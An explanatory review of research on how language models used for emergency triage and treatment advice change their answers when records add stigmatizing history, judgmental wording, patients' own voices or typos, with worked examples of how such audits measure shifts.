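*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. When the summary described a patient as a heavy user of the emergency department, the choice of who goes first moved away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. This label worked against patients in every model and in both hospitals' data. A psychiatric history had the same effect in up to 9.5% of comparisons.

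Young and Matthews also list age among the harmful factors, along with homelessness and substance use. Race, language and insurance did not reliably push the sicker patient back, though they may still have changed some choices.

At a rate of 9.4%, one added line would put the wrong patient first in 94 of 1,000 such pairs. This was the worst result for that label, and Alexander reports that results varied a lot between models. The pairs were also designed to be close calls, so one line should reverse fewer decisions in a real waiting room, where many patients clearly differ in how ill they are. If a model is simply unstable, some choices will also move towards the sicker patient, so the net harm would be smaller than 9.4%.

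The researchers knew which patient had deteriorated, so they could tell when a change in a model's answer was harmful without deciding whether the added fact should matter. But the added history wasn't in the original summary, and a patient who really had visited 17 times in a year might have had a different chance of deteriorating. The experiment shows that the label led the models to wrong answers about these patients, but not how much a true history of frequent visits should count.

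Some of the added details also contained medical information. In one of UT Southwestern's two example pairs, the neutral phrase is "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and the stigmatizing phrase is "17 visits in the past 12 months". The neutral phrase mentions chronic illness, which could reasonably raise a patient's priority, while the stigmatizing phrase gives no reason for the visits.

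In the second example, "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" becomes "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These phrases describe different medical situations, because someone who injected heroin today has a higher risk of an overdose and of a serious infection of the blood or heart valves. Alexander reports that the stigmatizing phrase had a worse effect than the neutral one in every comparison. If that includes the heroin example, the models gave lower priority to the patient at higher risk, which a difference in tone could not justify.

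### One added line in 352 children's cases

Aljohani and colleagues, whose housing and insurance results appear above, also tested whether a patient's history changes a model's answers. They used ten open models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Their main test set contained 352 visits to a children's emergency department, chosen because the records were fairly complete.

For each fact, the researchers tried two opposite lines, such as a psychiatric diagnosis and no psychiatric history. They compared the model's rating after each line with its rating of the case alone.

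They checked beforehand whether the models gave stable answers. They left MedGemma-4B-PT out of the bias analysis because it gave the same level in all five runs for only 3.72% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B and a version they had trained further for triage were both perfectly stable, so random variation between runs can't explain the changes in either model's answers.

This further training, called fine-tuning, used 245 expert-written practice cases and 117,247 cases that a language model had written up, each with the level that a nurse had assigned. The table shows how history changed the urgency levels given by the original and the fine-tuned Qwen. Each cell gives the percentage of cases that moved to a less urgent level, then the percentage that moved to a more urgent one. For a recent hospital stay, the original model has a single figure, which is the percentage that moved in either direction.

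| Line added to the record | Original Qwen | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis and past psychiatric hospital stay | 1.70 / 14.20 | 3.41 / 4.83 |
| No psychiatric history | 10.23 / 2.56 | 6.82 / 0.85 |
| Active substance-use disorder, treated before | 19.89 / 6.53 | 2.56 / 5.11 |
| No substance use | 10.80 / 2.27 | 3.98 / 1.42 |
| In hospital within 30 days for a related complaint | 30.97 in total | 1.99 / 4.83 |
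| Not in hospital in the past year | 21.88 / 2.56 | 5.68 / 0.57 |
| Several emergency visits for similar complaints | 19.32 / 5.97 | 5.11 / 1.99 |
| No emergency visits in six months | 19.60 / 3.12 | 6.25 / 0.28 |
| Once left hospital against medical advice | 10.51 / 10.23 | 1.99 / 2.84 |
| Earlier discharge home in stable condition | 12.78 / 2.56 | 2.27 / 1.14 |

Adding a line about repeat visits moved 19.32% of cases to a less urgent level in the original model, and adding the opposite line, that the child had made no visits in six months, moved 19.60%. The answers hardly differed between the two lines, and were slightly more urgent with repeat visits. Comparing the repeat-visit line only with the case that had neither line would make the model appear to discriminate against frequent visitors.

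The totals for recent hospital stays have the same problem, because they don't show the direction of the changes. The fine-tuned model changed 6.82% of its answers when a line said the child had been in hospital within 30 days, and 6.25% when it said the child had not been in hospital for a year. The original model changed 30.97% and 24.43%. Despite the fine-tuned model's similar totals, most of its changes after a recent stay were towards more urgency, while nearly all of its changes after a year without one were towards less.

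To measure the effect of a history, researchers have to compare the two versions with each other and keep track of the direction of change. One way is to subtract the share of cases that moved down in urgency from the share that moved up, and compare the result between the two versions. For psychiatric history in the original model, the balance is 12.5 points towards more urgency with a diagnosis and 7.7 points towards less urgency without one, a difference of about 20 points, or 71 of the 352 children.

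By the same calculation, leaving hospital against advice made the original model's answers more urgent by about 10 points, and repeat visits made them more urgent by 3. A substance-use disorder made them less urgent by 5. In the fine-tuned model, all five troubled histories led to more urgent answers than their opposites, by 2 to 8 points, so fine-tuning reversed the effect of substance use. Each change counts once in these balances, whether a child moved by one level or two.

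The flip rate is also unknown, because Aljohani and colleagues report how far each version moved from the bare case, but not how many children got a different level in one version than in the other. For repeat visits in the original model, that share could be anywhere from 3%, if both lines changed the levels of mostly the same children in the same direction, to 48%, if they changed the levels of entirely different children.

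A further analysis suggests that the added lines did not all affect the same borderline cases. For each pair of lines, the researchers scored a case +1 if both led to the same wrong level, −1 if only one led to a wrong level, and 0 if neither did. In the original model, the average score for lines about substance use paired with lines about how the child arrived was −0.228, which means that only one of the two led to a wrong level in at least 22.8% of cases.

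### Reassuring lines and implausible ones

The clearest pattern in the original model was that reassuring lines in the record lowered the urgency it assigned. When the record stated that the child had not been in hospital in the past year, the model moved 77 of the 352 children to a less urgent level and nine to a more urgent one. "No substance use" and "no psychiatric history" had the same effect on fewer children.

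Part of this may be sensible, since a child who has rarely needed care is probably healthier than average. But most readers will assume there is no psychiatric illness if the record doesn't mention one, so a line confirming it adds little. If a hospital's software fills in "none" for every blank field, a model could rate its patients as less urgent than it would rate the same children at a hospital that leaves the fields blank, even though the added entries contain no real information.

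Some lines may also have been implausible, because the researchers added the same lines to every case. If the 352 children included toddlers, as an emergency department for children normally would, some records described a toddler with an active substance-use disorder. A parent, not the child, would usually decide to leave hospital against medical advice. The source data also contained the child's past medical history, so an added line could contradict the rest of the record. A model's answer to a contradictory record is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real patient with that history.

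Aljohani and colleagues break down the results by factor only for the two Qwen versions. For the other models, they give totals across all eighteen factors, including those unrelated to history. MedGemma-27B-IT, a larger model that Google trained for medicine, changed its answer in 41.18% of tests. It moved cases to a less urgent level in 31.92% of tests and to a more urgent one in 9.26%. Medical training did not make this model ignore added context, but the total doesn't show how much of the change came from medical history.

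### An instruction not to use history

The instruction to disregard background facts also covered earlier emergency visits, hospital stays and discharges. This is hard to reconcile with Aljohani and colleagues' view that a recent hospital stay can be a real sign of urgency. They describe the fine-tuned model's more urgent answers after such a stay as cautious.

If a four-year-old went home from hospital six days ago after pneumonia and is now back with a cough, a triage nurse would want to know about the earlier stay, because the treatment may have failed. In the added line, the earlier stay was for a related complaint. As with the concern about safety at home, a model that rated the case as more urgent would break the rule but might well be right.

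The results for history therefore reflect both how well a model follows an instruction and whether it treats patients fairly. This is less of a problem for insurance or housing, which seldom affect how quickly a child needs a doctor. Aljohani and colleagues leave history out of their main averages for this reason and report it separately. But their overall figures cover all the factors, including history. The fine-tuned model changed its answer in 5.27% of tests, compared with 16.02% for the original, and part of that improvement may come from ignoring history that a nurse would have used.

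### Does the fine-tuned model still react to an emergency?

A model could have a low rate of change because it ignores every added line. To rule this out, the researchers ran a positive control, a change that should alter the answer. They added signs of serious illness to the same cases and counted how often the rating became more urgent.

The fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case when the added line described an active seizure or a child who was turning blue and needed help to breathe. It did so in 92.61% of cases for severe breathing difficulty with low oxygen, 89.77% for severe pain and 89.49% for new confusion. The figure was only 39.49% when the line described a probable need for blood tests, imaging, fluids and medicine, partly because needing more resources should only affect children at the two least urgent levels. The same line also moved 5.11% of cases to a less urgent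 level, although needing more resources should not make a case less urgent.

The original model did worse on nearly all of these tests. It raised the urgency in 85.80% of cases after the line about a seizure was added. Some of the other children might already have been at the most urgent level, but this could be true of at most 5.40% of all cases, because the same model raised the urgency in 94.60% of cases when the child was turning blue. So at least 8.80% of children stayed at a lower level even though the record described a seizure.

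Fine-tuning made this model react more strongly to signs of illness and less to background facts, which is good evidence that it had not simply learned to ignore extra text. However, the control did not test whether the model still reacts to a past illness that should worry a nurse, because all eight added lines describe the child's present condition or needs.

A fever in a child on chemotherapy, for instance, can be an emergency even if the child looks fairly well, because the treatment weakens the immune system. A model that disregarded all history would pass all eight tests but miss this emergency. Adding "on chemotherapy" to cases with a fever would be a better control for this kind of fact, if the prompt allowed the model to use it.

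### Why psychiatric history had opposite effects

Psychiatric history lowered patients' priority in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment but raised it when Aljohani and colleagues tested the original Qwen. The results probably differ because the tasks differed as well as the patients. Jarrett and colleagues made models choose between two patients, so any doubt about one patient's symptoms helped the other. Aljohani and colleagues asked for a level on a fixed scale, where patients don't compete with each other.

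The scale itself may also contribute, because it puts patients at high risk or in severe distress at level 2, and a model may associate a past stay in a psychiatric hospital with a risk of self-harm. That history would be a good reason to act quickly for a drowsy teenager who might have taken an overdose, but assigning level 2 to a child with a broken wrist and no other worrying signs would usually be overtriage.

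A change in priority, in either direction, does not by itself establish diagnostic overshadowing. The lower priorities in the adult-style records of a general emergency department fit that explanation better, because a model that attributed the symptoms to mental illness would rate them as less dangerous. To test this, researchers could rerun the same pairs and ask each model for a diagnosis before it chooses a priority. If the physical diagnosis disappeared whenever the record mentioned psychiatric emergencies, overshadowing would be the likely explanation. If the diagnosis stayed the same and only the priority fell, the cause would have to be something else.

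The results for substance use are more similar. Substance use lowered priority in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment and urgency in the original Qwen, though it slightly raised urgency after fine-tuning. The results for frequent visits differ again. Frequent visits did harm in all of Jarrett and colleagues' models but made little difference in the children's cases once we compare the two opposite lines. A hospital therefore can't assume that a history that is harmless in one model or type of decision will be harmless in another.

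### Obesity, HIV, disability and chronic pain

Obesity, HIV, disability and chronic pain carry a stigma, as psychiatric illness and substance use do, but they are not among the eighteen factors that Aljohani and colleagues tested. Some experiments have included patients with these conditions but varied something else. Young and Matthews describe one in which researchers gave ChatGPT the records of 100 patients with HIV and changed only their race. Their own audit used a set of cases that includes chronic pain, but varied race and sex. Such designs can show whether race or sex changes a model's answers about patients with a given condition, but not whether the condition itself does.

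A proper test of these conditions needs more detail than the diagnosis. HIV makes a fever more dangerous if the patient's immune system is weak, but much less so if treatment has controlled the virus for years. A line that reads only "HIV positive" doesn't distinguish these cases, so a more urgent answer could reflect either caution or stigma. Stating that treatment is working would remove much of that doubt.

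Obesity allows a cleaner test, modelled on Singh's comparison of patients on either side of the cutoff. Researchers could give a model two versions of a chart, one with the patient's weight just below the obesity cutoff and the other with a weight a pound or two higher, just above the cutoff, and the word "obese" added. The difference in weight is too small to matter medically, so if the model ordered fewer tests for the heavier patient, the label would be the likely cause.

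## Does the way a history is worded change the answer?

Yes, and sometimes a single sentence is enough to change it. Leading models recommend less treatment when a note casts doubt on a patient than when a neutral note describes the same illness. Smaller models make more diagnostic errors when patients tell the story in their own voice, and slang can change a model's advice about whether to see a doctor. But some of the test notes also differ in their facts, so tone doesn't explain all of the measured effect.

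### The same fact, recorded two ways

*Artificial Intolerance* divides stigmatizing language into three kinds: doubt about what the patient says, blame for not following medical advice, and maligning, which means contempt for the patient's character or background. These pairs come from its test notes.

| Kind | Stigmatizing wording | Neutral wording | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" | Nothing |
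| Blame | "failed to start the aquatic therapy I recommended" | "has not started the aquatic therapy I recommended" | Nothing |
| Blame | "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" | "unable to get his last hydroxyurea refill" | Why he missed the drug |
| Maligning | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" | Why he comes, and how often |

Some differences in wording are much smaller. *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students about the language of records, contrasts a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The word "stating" presents the pain as a claim rather than a fact. Doctors need to record who reported what, so "states" isn't always a sign of disbelief.

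Estimates of how often stigmatizing language appears in medical records depend on how it is defined. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* used a short list of well-documented terms for three conditions and found them in 2.5% of hospital admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatizing language in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note.

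Negative wording is much more common in some patients' notes than in others'. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* found words such as "refuse" and "noncompliant" in 15% of notes about people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, compared with 7% for Black patients without the disease and 3% for a comparison group. A model could therefore use these words as a proxy for race.

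### What a doubting note does to human readers

In a 2018 experiment, Anna Goddu and colleagues randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents to read either a neutral or a stigmatizing note about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease. *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019) gives the final figures. Readers of the stigmatizing note had a less positive attitude towards the patient (an average score of 20.3, against 25.1) and chose less aggressive pain treatment (4.7, against 5.3).

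Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018) reports that even readers who recognized the language as stigmatizing were more likely to treat the man's pain less aggressively.

An effect on real patients is harder to show. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* compared 221 hospital stays with and without stigmatizing language. The two groups did not differ significantly in costs, readmissions within 30 days, departures against medical advice or the share of patients who started medication for addiction. But most of the language was mild, such as "substance abuse", and the hospital had a strong addiction service. With only 221 stays, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

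### Nine models and up to 21 stigmatizing phrases

*Artificial Intolerance* applied the same idea to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Two of its researchers, Mary Catherine Beach and Somnath Saha, had also worked on the 2018 experiment.

Clinical experts wrote one neutral note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread pain without a visible cause). They prepared 21 stigmatizing replacements for wording in each note, seven of each of three kinds. Some versions of a note contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 replacements drawn from the full set, while others contained 1, 4 or 7 of a single kind.

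The researchers produced every version for 128 combinations of name, age, gender and race. The sickle cell patient was always Black, so for that patient they varied sexual orientation instead of race. This came to 1,920 prompts per model for each condition, and 69,120 in total.

A single stigmatizing sentence significantly shifted the models' answers towards less intensive care (in the statistical sense), and adding more sentences increased the shift. The shift was largest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. No blood test or scan can confirm fibromyalgia, so the model has little evidence besides the patient's account. Qwen and DeepSeek shifted most, and GLM, another Chinese model, shifted least.

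Doubt reduced treatment the most, while blame and maligning reduced it somewhat less. The researchers also had the models fill in a questionnaire about attitudes to the patient, covering respect and how likely the patient was to exaggerate discomfort or abuse drugs. Blame worsened the answers the most, followed by maligning and then doubt. The order may differ because doubt weakens the evidence that the patient is seriously ill, while blame mainly makes the patient look like a worse person.

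The questionnaire scores fell in every model and condition, even where the treatment decision hardly changed. One question was how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and a model given a note that says "noncompliant" several times may just be repeating the note, so the lower scores aren't evidence of dislike for the patient.

Wording had a much larger effect than name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. This fits Young and Matthews's finding that stating a patient's race and sex hardly changed pain treatment. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because a heavily stigmatizing note changes most of its sentences, while changing the patient's race alters only a word or two.

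### Did only the wording change?

The notes differ in facts as well as wording, although the researchers kept vital signs and laboratory results identical and attribute the whole effect to language. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while in the stigmatizing one he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". "Sometimes" has become "frequently", and running out early is new information that could reasonably make a doctor more careful with opioids.

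The fibromyalgia notes differ in a similar way. In the neutral note, the patient hopes a drug will make exercise possible, while in the stigmatizing note he refuses to exercise until he gets the drug. The stigmatizing sickle cell note adds that the man was outside a McDonald's and that his girlfriend asked for a bus token. These details signal poverty, which can change a model's answer by itself.

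The notes with all 21 replacements therefore test tone, altered facts and social cues together. Replacing "reports" with "claims" isolates tone better. Many of the doubt phrases only change a verb or add quotation marks, so the strong result for doubt suggests that tone has an effect of its own. Comparing only such pairs would show how large that effect is.

### Does a higher score mean better care?

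Each patient had four treatment options. The most dismissive scored 0, the two intermediate options scored 50, and the most comprehensive scored 100. For the patient with obesity and knee pain, the options were to continue the current plan (0), order an MRI scan (50), refer him to a surgeon (50), or do both (100).

A higher score therefore means more treatment, or more of what the patient asked for, which isn't always better. The man with knee pain has no significant swelling and hasn't yet tried several of the recommended therapies. A good doctor might continue with exercise or wait for a scan before involving a surgeon, and those answers would score 0 or 50.

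The top option for sickle cell disease is 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, given into a vein. The patient already takes large daily doses of opioids, so he may need that much. But he is asleep when the second note begins and is not keeping his oxygen mask on. Too much hydromorphone can stop a patient's breathing, so a doctor could sensibly start with the 1 mg option and give more if that did not help.

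For cirrhosis, a higher score is easier to defend. The patient wants an evaluation for a liver transplant and has not drunk alcohol for 18 months. His blood results put him at about 16 to 18 on MELD, a standard measure of liver disease severity, depending on the version used. Doctors usually consider a transplant evaluation at a score of 15 or higher. If a model drops the referral because of the wording "claims to have remained abstinent", the patient misses an evaluation he needs.

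The scale can also miss such a loss, because admitting him to remove excess fluid and referring him for a transplant evaluation both score 50. If a model switched from the referral to the admission, its score would stay the same even though the patient would have lost his route to a transplant.

A difference in scores that comes only from wording is unjustified, even where the higher score isn't the better choice. The scale is better for detecting that wording changed the answers than for measuring how much harm this would do.

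### Longer reasoning and rewritten notes

The researchers tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. One, having the model reason longer before answering, reduced the effect but did not remove it. The benefit shrank as the notes became more stigmatizing, and it almost disappeared for Gemini in the cirrhosis case.

In the second remedy, the model rewrote the note in neutral language and then based its decision on the new version. The prompt defined the three kinds of stigmatizing language and instructed the model to keep all important clinical facts and add nothing. This worked less well than longer reasoning. *Artificial Intolerance* concludes that models struggle to identify stigmatizing language even though it influences them.

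Even a perfect rewrite would differ from the neutral note in its facts, which may also explain some of the remaining gap. A rewrite can turn "in our ED frequently" into "often visits the emergency department", but it can't restore the 8 to 10 pain crises a year that the first writer left out. It also has to keep the claim that the man runs out of oxycodone early.

### When patients tell their own story

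Patients' own accounts can also lead a model to a different answer. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 cases from US medical exam questions in three voices: a clinician, a patient worried about money and work, and a patient who drew on family, tradition and metaphor. An automated check confirmed that each retelling kept every original fact, and three physicians found no missing or altered facts in a sample of 300.

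Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) then answered the questions. On average, they were right 63.5% of the time in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the voice with money worries and 53.1% in the traditional voice. The two non-clinical voices therefore led to an average of 26% more wrong answers than the clinical voice. Every model did worse with them, and the gap was no smaller in the larger models. No leading commercial models were tested.

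In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become irritable, forgetful and rude to customers. The correct diagnosis is Pick's disease, a form of dementia that changes behaviour and language. Eight of 11 models chose it when the history was written in the clinical voice, but only two did when it was written in either patient voice. Most of the others chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations, although the man denies having any.

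The researchers suggest that the models misread a metaphor in the traditional version, where the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". This can't be the whole explanation, because the models gave exactly the same mix of answers to the version about money, where he says plainly that he "ain't seeing things".

The retellings differed in more than voice. The patients' stories were more than twice as long as the clinical versions, often added details such as a home remedy, and gave the age as a number only about half the time. The model that wrote them also ran with more randomness than for the clinical versions. Singh and colleagues examined several of these differences. In 106 cases where both patient stories gave the age and added at most one relevant detail, the gap was still 6.5 points. In 84 cases, the story about money happened to end with the entire original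 vignette, and models still did 6.8 points worse than with the clinical version. Missing facts can't explain that result, but the extra material might.

The researchers then compared several remedies in the 11 models that could carry them all out.

| Method | Correct, clinical voice (%) | Correct, patient voices (%) | Gap in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
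| Reason step by step | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Both of these | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Extract the facts into a fixed form first | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical vignette first | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

Rewriting the story as a vignette halved the accuracy gap by improving the answers for patients who had been getting less accurate ones. Extracting the facts into a form also halved the gap, but did so by making the answers worse for everyone. Telling the model to ignore style narrowed the gap slightly, and only because accuracy fell on histories written in the clinical voice.

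Rewriting also introduced false details. About a third of the rewritten patient stories gave a numerical age the patient had not stated, typically off by eight years. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the voice, contained an invented vital sign, test result or dose. A wrong age may not change the answer to an exam question, but an invented dose in a real record could harm someone. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's original account visible to the clinician.

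### Typos, slang and tone

Smaller changes to a message can also affect the answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways, for example by adding typos, extra spaces, anxious phrasing or colourful language. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. The messages came from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 posts on a Reddit medical forum.

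The researchers reran the original messages to measure how often the answers changed when the wording stayed the same. Colourful language changed the advice about managing at home 12.9 percentage points more often than a rerun did, and typos changed it 7.0 points more often.

Only some of these changes clearly shifted the advice towards less care. Colourful language switched the advice from professional care to managing at home 6.5 points more often than a rerun did, and writing everything in lowercase did so 5.2 points more often. Typos made the advice less stable, but their 1.0-point increase in such switches was not statistically significant.

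MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. This overstates the increase, because the figure counts changes in both directions. Changes towards managing at home rose by an average of 4.6 points. Overall accuracy did not fall, which suggests that other errors, such as unnecessary visits, became rarer, but patients who wrongly stayed at home would still be worse off.

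Rewriting a message might also change how serious the symptoms sound. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked ten physicians to judge original and altered cases, without showing any physician two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). With colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

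The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average across the tone and gender changes, and Qwen's fell by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point, but the researchers had selected the cases for that stability, so the small change is weak evidence of how stable physicians are. The result does show that the models changed their answers where most physicians saw no reason to.

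The 2026 models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. The two studies used different models and found effects in different directions, so informal writing doesn't reliably lead to less care.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real people's writing instead of artificial changes. They placed a user's earlier chat before a new question about whether a symptom needed medical attention. Llama 3 answered differently for Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions, and overall it was more likely to advise Black users to seek care. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models were uncertain, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary questions. The earlier chats differed in subject as well as style.

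### Can a hospital clean its records?

If wording distorts the answers, a hospital could try to find and replace stigmatizing language before a model reads the notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* tested two small Llama models as detectors on 3,643 hospital notes. In its most accurate setting, the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes but correctly cleared only 47.4% of the neutral ones.

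The prompt in that setting included six examples, three stigmatizing and three neutral. Without them, the same model correctly labeled 98.3% of neutral notes but only 15.2% of stigmatizing ones. Adding the examples made it flag far more notes of both kinds as stigmatizing.

Many of the false alarms were long notes about complicated illnesses. The model misclassified plain descriptions of fractures, chronic disease or complications after surgery as judgments of the patient. If software then softened or deleted those passages, the sickest patients' records could lose the most information.

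False alarms become a bigger problem when stigmatizing language is rare. About half of the notes in this test contained it, so 63% of the model's flags were correct. If only 1 in 40 notes contained stigmatizing language, as in the admission notes mentioned earlier, the same error rates would produce about 24 correct flags and 513 false ones per 1,000 notes.

Models detect stigmatizing language better when they are trained for the task. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned another 8-billion-parameter Llama model to find stigmatizing language about addiction, and it reached 97.2% accuracy on intensive-care notes. It did worse when the meaning depended on context, as in a "junky" cough. The model was also tested at a second hospital, using a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed notes and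 false alarms. It scored 0.978 on a balanced sample but 0.759 on the hospital's full set of notes, only 0.72% of which contained such language.

A correctly flagged passage may need to be reworded rather than deleted. One of the most common terms in Sethi and colleagues' data was "alcoholic cirrhosis". Changing it to "alcohol-related cirrhosis" removes the label and keeps the cause. Deleting "alcoholic" would also remove the cause, which matters for decisions about treatment and transplants.

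The same applies to "noncompliant". The Hospitalist reports Saha's point that doctors need to record when a patient isn't taking a medicine, so that the next doctor doesn't prescribe too much. Suppose a man's blood pressure is high because he has been missing doses. If the cleaned record no longer mentions this, a model may suggest doubling the dose. If he then starts taking the pills as prescribed, his blood pressure could fall dangerously low. Replacing "noncompliant" with "has missed most doses this month because he could not get to the pharmacy" would keep the fact and show the next doctor what to fix, but this is possible only if someone recorded the reason.

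## How do researchers find out which factors matter?

Most researchers start with a list of facts they suspect will influence the model, add each one to the same set of cases and measure how the answers change. This method only tests factors that someone thought to list. To find others, researchers delete facts from real records, compare a model's explanations with its behaviour, or examine the model's internal computations as it processes the text.

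### From a list of suspects to a measured shift

An audit of this kind has four steps.

1. List the candidate factors, using earlier research, clinicians' experience or suggestions from another language model.
2. Write the versions of each case: one without the factor, one with a line that states it and, in better designs, one with the opposite line.
3. Run every version with the same instructions and settings, with repeats if the model's answers vary.
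4. Compare the answers case by case and measure the shift.

For triage, the measures use three ESI levels per case: the model's answer without the added line (A), its answer with the line (B) and the correct level (C). A higher ESI number means less urgent, so B is greater than A when the line makes the model's answer less urgent.

- Flip rate = (number of cases where B ≠ A) ÷ (number of cases)
- Mean shift = (sum of B − A over all cases) ÷ (number of cases)
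- Undertriage shift = (share of cases where B > C) − (share where A > C)
- Overtriage shift = (share of cases where B < C) − (share where A < C)

Here are ten invented cases in which the added line says that the patient is unemployed.

| Case | Correct level (C) | Without the line (A) | With the line (B) | B − A | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 | New undertriage |
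| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 | New undertriage |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | +1 | New undertriage |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | New overtriage |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | New overtriage |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | Corrects an undertriage |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | None (overtriaged both times) |

Adding the line about unemployment changed six of the ten answers, a flip rate of 60%. The three increases and three decreases cancel out, so the mean shift is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the mean would conclude that unemployment made no difference. Undertriage rose from one case (case 6) to three (cases 1 to 3), and overtriage rose from one (case 10) to three (cases 4, 5 and 10), an increase of 20 percentage points each. The model got eight cases right without the line and four with it.

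*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a real audit of sex bias, found a similar pattern. It tested five models on 9,346 emergency cases, each in a male and a female version. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super gave the two versions different urgency levels in 43.8% of pairs, yet the share of patients it put in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points between the sexes. Much of the disagreement within pairs was probably instability, because 63.5% of the model's answers still differed after the researchers removed the name, age and sex from both versions.

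A flip rate can also mislead because it doesn't show which way the answers changed. In the same audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had nearly equal flip rates, 12.0% and 11.7%. But when the answers for the man and the woman differed, the woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man with DeepSeek and 1.34 times as often with Gemini. Kearney and colleagues therefore give two scores for medical advice, one for how often the answers differ between groups and one for which group the model more often tells to seek care.

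Measuring undertriage and overtriage also requires a correct urgency level to compare with. Young and Matthews used the level a nurse had assigned, so "undertriage" in their study means that the model rated the patient as less urgent than the nurse did.

### Zhang's 32 factors

Zhang followed these steps with an unusually long list of 32 factors. Zhang collected factors from earlier research, asked ChatGPT for more that should not directly affect the ESI level, and then reviewed them all by hand. The final list includes insurance and past emergency visits, as well as air quality, time of arrival and whether buses were running.

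ChatGPT also drafted a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each factor, which Zhang edited. The added sentence came first in the prompt, before the patient's sex, race, age, complaint and vital signs. GPT-4o-mini rated each of the 220 hospital visits without an added sentence and with each favourable and unfavourable sentence separately. Running all 65 versions of each visit once takes 220 × 65 = 14,300 ratings.

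For about three quarters of the factors, the favourable and unfavourable sentences led to significantly different average ratings. At the 5% threshold Zhang used, we would expect only one or two such results among 32 factors by chance, so most of them probably reflect real effects of the sentences. The results come from one small model that was already old when the study appeared, so they don't tell us which factors affect current models.

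Comparing both sentences with the bare case shows whether an effect depends on the direction of the wording. For some factors, the unfavourable sentence makes the rating more urgent and the favourable one less urgent. For others, the effect appears whichever way the factor is worded, as with past emergency visits in the children's cases.

Suppose an unfavourable sentence about housing changes the average level by −0.10 and a favourable one changes it by +0.06. The difference, −0.16, shows that the model responds to whether the housing is good or bad. Now suppose the two sentences about air quality change the level by −0.10 and −0.08. The difference is only −0.02, but the two shifts average −0.09, so the rating becomes more urgent whether the air is clean or dirty.

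Zhang interprets the second kind of effect as a reaction to certain words regardless of their meaning. That is possible, but both sentences may also contain a reason for concern. The patient in the favourable sentence about primary care regularly sees a doctor "for chronic conditions", while the patient in the unfavourable one has no regular doctor. A nurse could reasonably be more careful with either patient.

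Zhang reports mean shifts rather than flip rates, so a factor that seems to have a negligible effect may have changed many ratings in both directions, as in the ten invented cases.

### Symptoms hidden in the wording

The unfavourable sentence about employment describes someone who "works irregular night shifts in manual labor and reports frequent fatigue". The favourable one describes an office worker with predictable daytime hours. Fatigue is a symptom, and in a patient with chest discomfort it may point to heart disease. The unfavourable sentence therefore has the same flaw as the one about the uninsured patient who delayed care.

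Zhang noticed that ChatGPT's drafts contained clinical information and removed some of it, but some remains. In the favourable sentence about distance from the hospital, the patient "arrived within 10 minutes of symptom onset". For a possible stroke, that timing could determine which treatments are available. The favourable sentence about transport also refers to "his symptoms" even when the patient is a woman.

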